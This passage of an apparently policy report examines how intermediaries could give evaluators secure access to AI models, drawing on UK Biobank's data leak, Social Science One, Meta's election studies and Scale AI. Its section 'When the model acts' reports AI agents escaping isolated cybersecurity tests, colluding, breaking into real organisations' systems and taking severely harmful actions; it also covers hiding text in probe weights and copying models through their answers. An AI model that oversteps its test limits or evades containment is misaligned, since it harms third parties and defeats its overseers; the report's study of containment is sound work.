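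Trained probes need a different kind of check. A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains on a model's internal states, for example to detect when the model is being deceptive. It might consist of 8,000 numbers, and no one can tell by looking at them whether they reveal sensitive information. Ritchie and colleagues name support vector machines, a common type of classifier, among the models that store some of their training examples, so releasing a probe of this type could also release internal states recorded during a confidential test. If anyone can download the model, a probe that locates its refusals could also help someone remove them.

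A dishonest evaluator could also hide text in the probe's numbers. If two bytes of each number make little difference to the probe's accuracy, 8,000 numbers have room for about 16,000 characters, or several pages. Rounding every number to a few digits would destroy most of that space, and the probe would probably work almost as well. This old defence may be more useful here than it is for tables. The intermediary could also allow only types of probe that don't store examples, and run GRAIMATTER's simulated attacks on the finished probe.

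### Harmless answers that add up

An outsider can sometimes copy a model just by querying it. For example, a simple model might multiply each of 100 inputs by a separate weight, then add up the results and a constant. This model has 101 unknown numbers, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to work them all out, even though each answer is a single number that is harmless on its own.

Nobody can recover a large language model's billions of weights this way, but someone who wants to copy the model may not need them, because they can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them. In 2023 a Stanford group spent a few hundred dollars collecting 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and training a small open model on them. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions in much the same way as the OpenAI model. Researchers at Berkeley later found that such imitations picked up the original's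 style much better than its knowledge. Someone more patient who concentrated on one skill, such as finding security flaws, might do better.

Output checking is badly suited to stopping someone from copying a model's ability by collecting its answers, because it protects individual records. A checker can refuse to release a count that would expose one publisher, but no single answer among 52,000 gives away the model's ability. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because it also protects individual records, and the model's ability isn't contained in any one record.

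The number of questions doesn't reliably show whether someone is copying the model, because a thorough safety evaluation could ask tens of thousands, and in a double-blind test the company can't see whether the questions concentrate on one skill. The intermediary can prevent copying more simply by keeping the answers. Copying requires their text, but an evaluator who wants to know how often a model helps with a dangerous request needs only a percentage and perhaps a hundred examples. The intermediary would have to count the exported examples across all of an evaluator's projects, and across evaluators who might be working together. It would also have to be careful from the start, because a company can close a query service, as Brännvall and colleagues point out, but recipients keep the answers they already have.

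### When the model acts

Trusted research environments (TREs) have only had to guard against people, because the data they hold, such as patient records, can't act on its own. AI agents can run commands, and they are told to break into systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A TRE that hosts an agent therefore also has to plan for the possibility that the agent might try to get out.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then entered Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

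The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It began on 23 July, stopped all such evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, Claude was trying to retrieve hidden information in an exercise built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies about how the environment was set up, and neither company knew.

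Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one of the same name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

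In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had a similar accident at Irregular. The model broke into a real website whose name matched a fictional target, again because somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake. The same post described a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack, but didn't specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet.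 It counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models.

| Tests | Did the testers intend internet access? | What the models reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own, disclosed 21 July | No, the models broke out | Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's with Irregular, January to July | No, open by mistake | Outside organisations' systems, in four incidents | Anthropic, looking back through its records |
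| OpenAI's with Irregular, reported 29 July | No, open by mistake | One real website | Irregular |
| AISI's, from 25 July | Yes | Outside accounts and services | AISI's security monitoring, on 28 July |

In the AISI case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that the other company's agent had left in public view. An intermediary that tests several companies' models would have to isolate the models from each other as well as from the outside world.

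Most of these cases started with ordinary human mistakes, and in July Anthropic described its own cases as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models. It later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points with clearer evidence that the targets were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those figures are uncertain because the models may have guessed correctly that the exercise was simulated. Even so, an intermediary can't contain a model just by telling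 it where the boundary is.

An intermediary may also be breached by an AI model. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A portal that publishes national statistics would hold little sensitive data, but if approved researchers used this one to access individual claims, the agent breached the kind of institution that people now want to control access to AI models.

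### What is left of the Five Safes

Of the five controls that British TREs use, "safe projects" carries over best to models. A panel can still ask whether a question is worth answering and whether the applicant needs the access. It should also ask about training, as the Foresight dispute suggests, and about exactly which systems a model may interact with during a test.

The "safe people" principle still works for the evaluators, but in an agent test the model is a user too. The threat of losing accreditation or going to prison deters people but not models, so the intermediary should treat every model as an untrusted user and give it access only to what the test requires. It should also give the model a way to stop and report a problem, which the January incident suggests can matter a great deal.

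The principle of safe data needs rethinking for models. A TRE can remove names from patients' records and keep most of their research value, but an evaluator may need to test a model at its most dangerous, with its safety filters off, and a company that removed the dangerous ability would spoil the test. OpenSAFELY's use of dummy data does carry over, since evaluators could find the faults in a test by running it on a weaker model first.

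Safe settings needs the most work. The usual design stops a person from downloading files, but an agent can spend a day trying one route after another. Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. A high-risk test should have no outside connection unless someone has justified one, and a person or program that can stop the run should monitor it live. Safe outputs has the same purpose as before but needs the new tools already described, including simulated attacks, limits on extracts and a running total of what each evaluator has taken.

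Tightening one control to make up for a weaker one, as health services often do, is much riskier with AI agents. AISI's staff are presumably as well vetted as any evaluators, but their vetting did nothing to keep the models inside the test.

### Who answers for containment

Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection before the tests began or watched the logs during them. Anthropic has since said that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and has set requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. This is sensible for one company but would be awkward as a general rule, because a company that sets the security standard for its own evaluators can set one that its critics can't meet.

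Whoever operates the machines on which a model acts should be responsible for containing it, under standards set by the government that designates the intermediary. Only the operator can see the whole network and shut it down. AISI ran its own machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, although the tests had already been running for three days. If the AI company is the operator, because the environment is on its premises, the public body should itself test the boundary before each high-risk run.

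The company should still tell the operator how the model has misbehaved in earlier tests, and the evaluator should still write down what the model may and may not touch. The operator should also have a deadline for notifying the model's developer and anyone the model has attacked. AISI told OpenAI about the problem six days after detecting it, and some victims in Anthropic's case found out months after the attack.

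A single shared operator could afford better security than a dozen small evaluators. But its mistakes would affect every company that used it, as Irregular's open connection affected both Anthropic and OpenAI.

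## How well intermediaries have kept data secure

Nobody can say with much precision how often intermediaries have let data escape. Several failures are well documented, but published incident counts from TREs and statistical offices are hard to find, and any count would miss the incidents that nobody noticed. The documented cases show that security depended heavily on whether users took a copy of the data away or worked on it where it was held.

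### Copies that nobody can recall

Before it adopted TREs, the English health service mostly shared records by sending them out. In 2014 Sir Nick Partridge reviewed roughly 3,000 releases made between 2005 and 2013, on behalf of the agency then responsible for NHS data. Auditors checked about a tenth of them in detail. They found lapses in how officials had approved and recorded releases, and could not always establish who had received the data. medConfidential (2026) still cited the review in its criticism of newer schemes.

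The NHS later audited organisations that held its data. A 2022 investigation of these audits by the medical journal BMJ, *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished*, reported that drug companies and universities had broken their data-sharing agreements and kept their access. An organisation can break an agreement without leaking data, for example by keeping records past the agreed date or storing them at a site it hadn't declared. But the NHS could discover such violations only by sending someone to check.

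The clearest figures come from UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2012 to 2024 it let approved researchers download data with names removed, under a contract that required them to delete it when their project ended. UK Biobank (2026) reported in June that about 700 of the roughly 1,500 institutions allowed to download data this way had not confirmed deleting it. Some researchers had also accidentally published participants' data by posting their analysis code on public sites such as GitHub with the data attached. UK Biobank pursues these cases, but it can't tell who copied a file before it was taken down. A minister told the House of Lords that the remaining downloaded copies were the most vulnerable data, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026).

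An AI model has leaked in much the same way. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues list this as a case of accidental exposure. Meta had chosen who could receive the model but could not control what they did with it afterwards.

### How data left UK Biobank's platform

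On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or seemed related to it, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one of these described tables that covered all 500,000 participants and included coded diagnoses.

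UK Biobank approached one seller as a potential buyer and received screenshots. The coded participant numbers in a dataset show which project received it, so staff could trace the screenshots to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had done the same through another registered researcher's account. Nobody has explained a mismatch in the remaining case. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, led from Shanghai.

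UK Biobank's June investigation concluded that the people who listed its health data for sale in China had taken it from its Research Analysis Platform, where researchers were supposed to use it without removing it. AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026) reported that the British government had at first said three Chinese institutions downloaded the data "legitimately". That would have made this another security failure involving data sent out to researchers.

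In August 2024 UK Biobank marked all its own data files on the platform as non-downloadable, but researchers still needed to export their results. A user could therefore modify participants' records, save them as a new file and export it as though it were an analysis, and nobody would check its contents. UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it reviewed researchers' publications, not the files they exported.

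Whether this counts as a TRE failure depends on the definition. If a TRE must check outputs, the platform wasn't one, but medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) complains that UK Biobank had told its funders it ran a secure data environment. Because the platform lacked output checking, its failure is weaker evidence against services such as OpenSAFELY, where two people approve every file. Still, an AI company can't assume that a service has every control its label implies.

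UK Biobank knew about the gap and had been working on an automated checking system since 2025. It had agreed with NHS England that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until the system was running. It estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Output checking seems to be the control that an intermediary under pressure will postpone, because it is expensive and delays users who have mostly done nothing wrong. The platform had been the default for 20 months when the listings came to light and had not stopped them, though an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the move to the platform the most important change because it stops people from downloading participants' records.

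Vetting didn't help either, because the people who exported the data in the two clearer cases were not the people UK Biobank had approved. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight has to continue after a project gets access. A supervised room would also stop a colleague from borrowing an evaluator's login.

### What UK Biobank and the government did next

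Alibaba removed the listings after both governments intervened, and UK Biobank banned the institutions it had linked to them. On 23 April UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone. It wrote to about 425,000 participants, 158 of whom had confirmed by 22 May that they wanted to withdraw. Its board accepted nine recommendations, including blocking exports until a checking system is in place, creating a dedicated security team, and auditing whether institutions have deleted their old downloads. In July the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance on how organisations should give approved users access to genetic data.

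Reopening took much longer than planned. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform to return in early May. In a later notice, *UKB-RAP* (2026), its chief executive, Rory Collins, promised a gradual return from September. Researchers would at first be unable to take out any results. Later, a limited number would be checked by hand, and automated checks would be in place by early 2027. In mid-November the platform was still shut. A security firm had cleared it, but the government and the bodies that control national health data had not yet approved its return, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

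It is still unclear how much harm the breach did. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, although a contractor it hired to investigate obtained an extract from one listing. UK Biobank's account relies heavily on what the hospitals told it, and it had only begun to review the platform's logs when it published its findings. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* calls the investigation "neither comprehensive nor forensic". That is harsh, because the report openly lists what UK Biobank could not verify, but UK Biobank can't rule out further exports without finishing its review of the logs.

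### What a clean record can prove

A TRE that does check outputs might reply that it has never had a breach. Suppose it has hosted 100 projects at a time for ten years, or 1,000 project-years, without one. If each project has a chance *p* of a breach in any year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, then, the record is compatible with any rate up to about 0.3% a year. Dividing three by the number of project-years gives approximately the same upper limit.

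An AI scheme with 40 projects and a breach rate at that ceiling of 0.003 per project-year would average 0.12 breaches a year, or about one every eight years. Over a five-year designation, it would have a 45% chance of at least one breach. The true rate could be far lower, but 1,000 project-years without a breach aren't enough to show that.

UK Biobank's report makes a similar mistake about re-identification. UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation, and the report gives the rate as less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. Even if each participant counts as a separate test, zero cases in 500,000 is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 500,000. That limit also assumes UK Biobank would have heard about every case, which is unlikely because someone who worked out a neighbour's diagnosis would have little reason to report it.

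Undetected breaches weaken the inference in the same way. If a TRE notices only one breach in five, a clean record limits the rate of *noticed* breaches to 0.3%, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The 40 AI projects could then have up to 0.6 breaches a year on average, most of which nobody would discover. Data theft is easy to miss because the original data is still there. UK Biobank's platform supplier looked for unusual downloads, and another firm routinely searched the internet and dark web for UK Biobank's data, but UK Biobank learned of the listings from an anonymous email. The independent expert who reviewed the response thought UK Biobank might not have found out without that email.

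The calculation also treats every project as a separate test of security. That is reasonable for breaches caused by a careless researcher, but a flaw in the platform affects every project at once. For platform flaws, 100 projects over ten years on one platform provide only ten years of evidence. Ten years without a failure are compatible with a yearly failure rate of up to about 26%.

A platform can also have a low rate of known breaches per project and still have a serious weakness. UK Biobank's platform let users export participants' records without any check. About 3,000 UK Biobank projects were under way in mid-2024. If the same number were active until April 2026, and all three exports happened in that period, the known rate was about three in 5,000 project-years, or 0.06% a year. That is a fifth of the upper bound for the TRE with no known breaches.

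An intermediary could provide better evidence than a clean record by testing itself. It could pay people to try to smuggle out dummy records, then publish how many attempts its staff caught. If they caught 18 out of 20, outsiders would have a rough estimate of the share of real breaches it would notice. It could also publish how many exports it blocked and how many shared logins it found. These figures would make a careful intermediary look worse than one that never checked, so the government should require them from every intermediary it designates.

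### AI companies' suppliers

AI companies already let many outsiders into parts of their systems, and these arrangements have had security breaches too. In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The group got in through an environment run for one of Anthropic's suppliers. According to Bloomberg, one member had access through work for a contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic named its other models. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the supplier's environment.

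The guess reportedly drew on information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce and grade training material for AI developers. Mercor linked that breach to a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect to AI models. So the compromised tool exposed one supplier, and information from that supplier helped outsiders get into another supplier's environment.

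As at UK Biobank, much of the problem was someone with legitimate access, or someone close to them, using that access for another purpose. Encryption would not have prevented that. The physical attacks on secure enclaves matter when the machine's owner is the threat, but an intermediary will probably face misused logins far more often.

Keeping the model in place limited the damage. As far as is publicly known, the group could use Mythos Preview but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could cut off access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. This protection is weaker for a model than for a medical record, because someone with a few hours' access to a model that can break into computers could do serious harm without copying it, and the model itself may act outside its environment.

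### How experts rate the risks

Hurel and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to compare the risks of different kinds of evaluator access. Their access-risk matrix rates a risk as high if the access is a main way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and a low rating means that it contributes only a little. The ratings for three of the matrix's rows are:

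| Risk | Querying the model | Training data | Evaluation data and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Medium | Low |
| Jailbreak (getting around safety controls) | High | Low | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | Low |
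| Accidental exposure | Low | High | High |
| Stolen or misused credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should have ended | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The two high ratings for training data are plausible. A competitor that learned how a company selected and processed its data would know much of how the model was made. In one accident the paper cites, a contractor left a folder publicly accessible that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. But the ratings apply to an evaluator who has the data or detailed information about it. Both risks would be much smaller if the evaluator with the biology question received only a rounded count and a verdict on the company's filter. The matrix has no separate ratings for access through an intermediary.

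The matrix's last rating for training data, which marks lingering access as not applicable, looks wrong. Presumably the rating considers only accounts that stay open after an evaluation. At UK Biobank, the equivalent problem was copies of data that outlasted the projects they were for, and it affected hundreds of institutions. An evaluator who downloaded part of a training set could also keep it after the evaluation ended. The matrix also has no row for incident records, so it is little help with the deleted-files case, where the data includes users' conversations.

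Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get to its models. The results are still worth considering because evaluators and cybersecurity specialists also took part and the paper argues for making access easier to grant. A bigger limitation is that the ratings are expert judgements, based on three online workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, as well as published research and incident reports. The paper calls the ratings indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of its real examples, such as the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, didn't involve outside evaluators.

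A company can use the matrix to decide which safeguards to put in place first, but a rating of "high" isn't a probability, so the company can't multiply it by 40 projects to estimate how many breaches to expect.

### One rich target or many weaker ones

A central store of several companies' secrets would attract spies and thieves, who would need to break into only one place. Without one, though, each company would deal separately with its own evaluators and suppliers, some of which have little money for security.

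Suppose six companies each give access to five outside organisations, and each of these 30 access points has a 1% chance of a breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is about 26%, and the expected number of exposures across all six companies is 0.3 a year. A breach at a central store would expose all six companies at once, so the store would match that expected number if its yearly chance of a breach were 5%. If the linked data were twice as damaging as the separate pieces, the central store would be the better choice only if its yearly chance of a breach were below 2.5%.

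A well-funded body might manage that, but it couldn't prove it from its record, because ruling out a yearly failure rate above 2.5% would take about 120 years without a failure. The comparison also depends on invented figures, and the 30 access points would not fail independently, as the Mercor breach shows. Even if the average loss were the same, losing all six companies' secrets on the same day may be much more serious than losing one company's secrets in each of six years, especially if the thief wants to know which safeguards the whole industry relies on.

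The aftermath of the UK Biobank breach is a good argument for central control, because an intermediary can shut down a shared platform much faster than it can track down copies of data. The charity began shutting its platform at 10:45 am on 23 April so that it would be closed before a ministerial statement expected at 11:15. At the time, it was still trying to find out whether about 700 institutions had deleted copies they should no longer have had.

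But the shutdown also stopped honest research. UK Biobank had to close every project because they all had the same gap, and it notified more than 28,000 researchers, some of whom were about to miss thesis deadlines. An AI company whose data had been safe would be just as unhappy if a leak from a competitor stopped its evaluations.

If each company kept its training data on its own premises and the intermediary controlled access and outputs, there would be no central store of data. A stolen evaluator login would then expose only one project at one company. Attackers would still have reason to target the intermediary's administrators, so the company should have to confirm any unusual change to the administrators' access, but it should not be able to block an approved evaluation. The government would also need to decide in advance who could stop an evaluation in an emergency and how quickly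 it could restart.

Incident records are harder to keep apart because somebody has to join them, but the linker does not need to store them permanently. In the deleted-files case, a key manager like Korea's would limit the linker to the matching records, and the linker could delete the joined file when the project ended. A thief who broke in during the project might find 60 incidents about one fault, which would still embarrass the three companies but be far less useful than their complete logs.

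## Who ends up controlling the intermediary

An intermediary can keep every record secure and still end up serving a party it should be independent of. To capture an intermediary this way, a party only has to control something the intermediary can't work without, such as its data, income or legal authority, so bribery is seldom necessary.

### A broker that had to wait for its data

In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One, an intermediary meant to give independent researchers access to Facebook's data. Their design separated the company from the research. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data Facebook held, and give up the right to publish what they learned in the process. Other scholars would apply for the data and publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for the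 grants, and the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, administered them.

But Facebook still held the data, and nobody could force it to share them. In August 2019, Nelson (2019) reported in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that the 83 chosen scholars had received only part of the data they had been told to expect, and that some could not complete their research. The foundations recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not supply the rest by 30 September. Facebook and Social Science One replied jointly that access would continue. In December, the project's founders and European advisers complained in a statement published by Social Science One that scholars still had only a "light" dataset of very limited scientific value, and that funders had begun to withdraw.

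The statement credited Facebook's data scientists for their efforts and blamed barriers inside and outside the company, so the delay may not have been deliberate. But it had much the same effect on the researchers as a refusal, and the academics could threaten Facebook only with bad publicity.

Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020, with random noise added to protect users. In September 2021 Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that the data did not match figures the company had just published about its most popular posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook had accidentally left out the users with no detectable political leaning, who made up about half of its American users. Giglietto was one of the advisers who had signed the December 2019 statement asking for independent auditors to verify platforms' data.

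The error does not look like manipulation, because it made Facebook look worse than it was. In an addendum to their earlier study of the dataset, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on the corrected figures, and the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. Their main finding still held, that the dataset exaggerates fake news because it covers only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times. The findings of other studies that used the dataset may not hold on the corrected figures.

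Two powers would probably have prevented most of this. One is a legal deadline with daily fines, like the one in the European health data rules. The other is a right to check the data against the company's records before researchers receive it. Someone who could ask Facebook how many American users the dataset covered, and compare the answer with the number it reported to investors, should have noticed that half were missing. The same check would keep an evaluator from mistakenly reporting that a set of AI training data is clean after seeing only part of it.

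### Independence by permission

For the 2020 US election, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) tried working with outsiders directly. Seventeen academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, designed studies with Meta's researchers. In some, users agreed to leave Facebook for a while or to see their feed in a different order. Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from it. According to Reissman's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, the academics agreed with Meta at the start to publish whatever they found.

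Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, watched more than 500 hours of the project's meetings as its independent observer. Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later projects. Most of the reasons Wagner gave Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* concern what the academics could not do without Meta.

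Meta's lawyers and privacy staff could veto parts of the work, and the company would not let the academics test new designs for its platforms. Meta gave users' raw data only to its own employees, so the academics checked code and watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that the staff would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was told no. After a journal accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

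Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. They had a good practical reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse. But the first four papers, published in July 2023, produced headlines suggesting that Facebook had not polarised Americans. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wrote that they added to evidence that its platforms' key features alone did not cause harmful polarisation. Stroud said this was "not the statement we would make", according to Just Security's *The Meta Studies*. The studies had lasted three months, at the end of a bitter campaign, when most people's views had probably already hardened. Columbia Journalism Review relays a report that Meta objected to *Science*'s cover line, "Wired to Split", and wanted a question mark after it, which the journal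 refused to add.

The researchers have defended their independence. They had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to a summary of press coverage in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the findings were a "huge illustration" of why platforms should make data available. Other scholars later wrote that such projects had let industry partners control how variables were coded. Two members of the team, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), strongly disagreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, though they agreed that companies have too much power over access.

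The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that the academics had relied on Meta's own classifiers and categories. They also objected that, while the studies were collecting data, Meta had changed its algorithm to reduce polarisation through "break glass" measures, which the original papers did not explicitly mention. Changing the system during a study could be more serious than a veto. Suppose the ordinary feed normally adds four points to a measure of polarisation, and the emergency changes cut that to one. An experiment that replaced the feed during that period would find an effect of one point, and everyone involved could report it honestly. An AI company could similarly tighten a safety filter during an evaluation, so an intermediary should receive a log of every change to the system under study.

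Wagner agrees with the researchers that the academics controlled their designs and conclusions, and accepts that they could not have done the work any other way. Wagner objects that Meta could decide whether there would be another project, and it decided against one. Markey (2024), a US senator, complained in a letter to Meta's chief executive that the company was not running a similar project for the 2024 election and had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on its platforms.

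### Ties that nobody declares

A company that controls access can also influence a whole field without interfering in any one study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the 295 papers mentioned such a tie anywhere, including in an author's job title.

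Only 21% of authors had ties, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Authors who published often in these journals nearly always had ties. Editors, who help decide what gets published, were more likely than authors to have ties, and no paper disclosed an editor's tie.

A tie is not evidence of bias, and the definition is broad. One paper written with a Microsoft researcher would count as a tie in a study of Facebook. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove companies steered the research. Experiments on sharing headlines may have suited both companies and researchers.

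A government choosing people to run an AI intermediary would draw on a similarly small group of experts. It should not rely on them to declare their interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public funding records and found that the records covered only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The government would have to ask for full financial histories and verify them with the companies.

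### When a customer buys half the supplier

Scale AI prepares and labels training data for AI companies, so it can learn what its customers are trying to teach their models. In June 2025 Meta, one of those customers, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence but kept a seat on Scale's board.

Scale had safeguards. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes. Scale promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would not see other customers' confidential information and that directors would step aside from decisions where they had a conflict. Scale's interim chief executive said Meta would have "no preferential access", according to Bloomberg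 Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). No evidence has emerged that Meta saw a rival's data.

Some rivals reportedly decided to leave anyway. Google, Scale's largest customer, accounted for $150 million of its $870 million revenue in 2024, according to Verdict. Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google planned to cut ties and was talking to Scale's competitors. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) cited reports that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also wanted to pull back.

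OpenAI's case is less clear. Its finance chief said after the deal that it would keep using Scale. Days later, a spokesperson told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that OpenAI was ending the work because it needed more specialised data, and had begun doing so before Meta invested. OpenAI also denied that the decision was related to its trade secrets, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. Scale blamed its layoffs on having expanded too fast.

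Scale has since shifted towards business and government customers. In July 2026 it appointed a former Google Cloud executive to run the company (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In December it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's clients, so Meta's rivals may not have left completely.

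Scale's customers could protect themselves by switching providers, and rivals such as Mercor reported a surge in demand. But a company legally required to send its incident records to one intermediary would have to keep sending them even if a competitor bought a stake in that intermediary.

Limits on ownership would have prevented the problem, but disclosure rules would not have, because the investment was legal and public. A government could bar AI companies and their investors from owning any part of an intermediary. It could also make the intermediary's designation lapse automatically if control changes, and require the data to be returned or destroyed. Finally, it could stop senior staff from moving to a data holder for a year or two. Wang's move may have worried Scale's customers as much as the investment did, because a director who steps aside from a decision still knows what he learned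 as chief executive.

### Records given to one agency for one purpose

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) holds names, dates of birth, identity numbers and earnings for nearly everyone in the country. People gave it this information so it could run the pension and disability systems. In early 2025 the agency gave access to this data to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that President Trump had set up. The staff said they were looking for fraud and waste.

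Two unions and a retirees' group sued under the Privacy Act, a 1974 law that lets an agency's employees see personal records only when they need them for their work. In March a federal judge in Maryland, Ellen Hollander, temporarily blocked DOGE's access. Her longer order in April let DOGE staff use anonymised records after training and background checks, and required a written reason before they could see anything that identified a person. In June the Supreme Court suspended that order while the government appealed, with three justices dissenting. The Court did not finally decide whether the access was lawful.

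In August the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud system without independent security oversight. SSA replied that the data was in a secure environment cut off from the internet and that it knew of no breach.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected some of its earlier statements to the court. It disclosed that DOGE staff had shared agency data through an outside company's server that SSA had not approved, and that SSA could not determine what they had put there. One of the staff had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to analyse voter rolls for evidence of fraud and overturn election results in some states. SSA had not seen evidence that the group received its data.

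A law limiting the records' use was in force the whole time. Within weeks, the plaintiffs persuaded a judge to apply it, but a higher court let the access resume before the courts had settled the main question. Later rulings can't guarantee that every copy has been deleted. The agency also gave the court incomplete information about its own conduct for months, apparently without knowing it.

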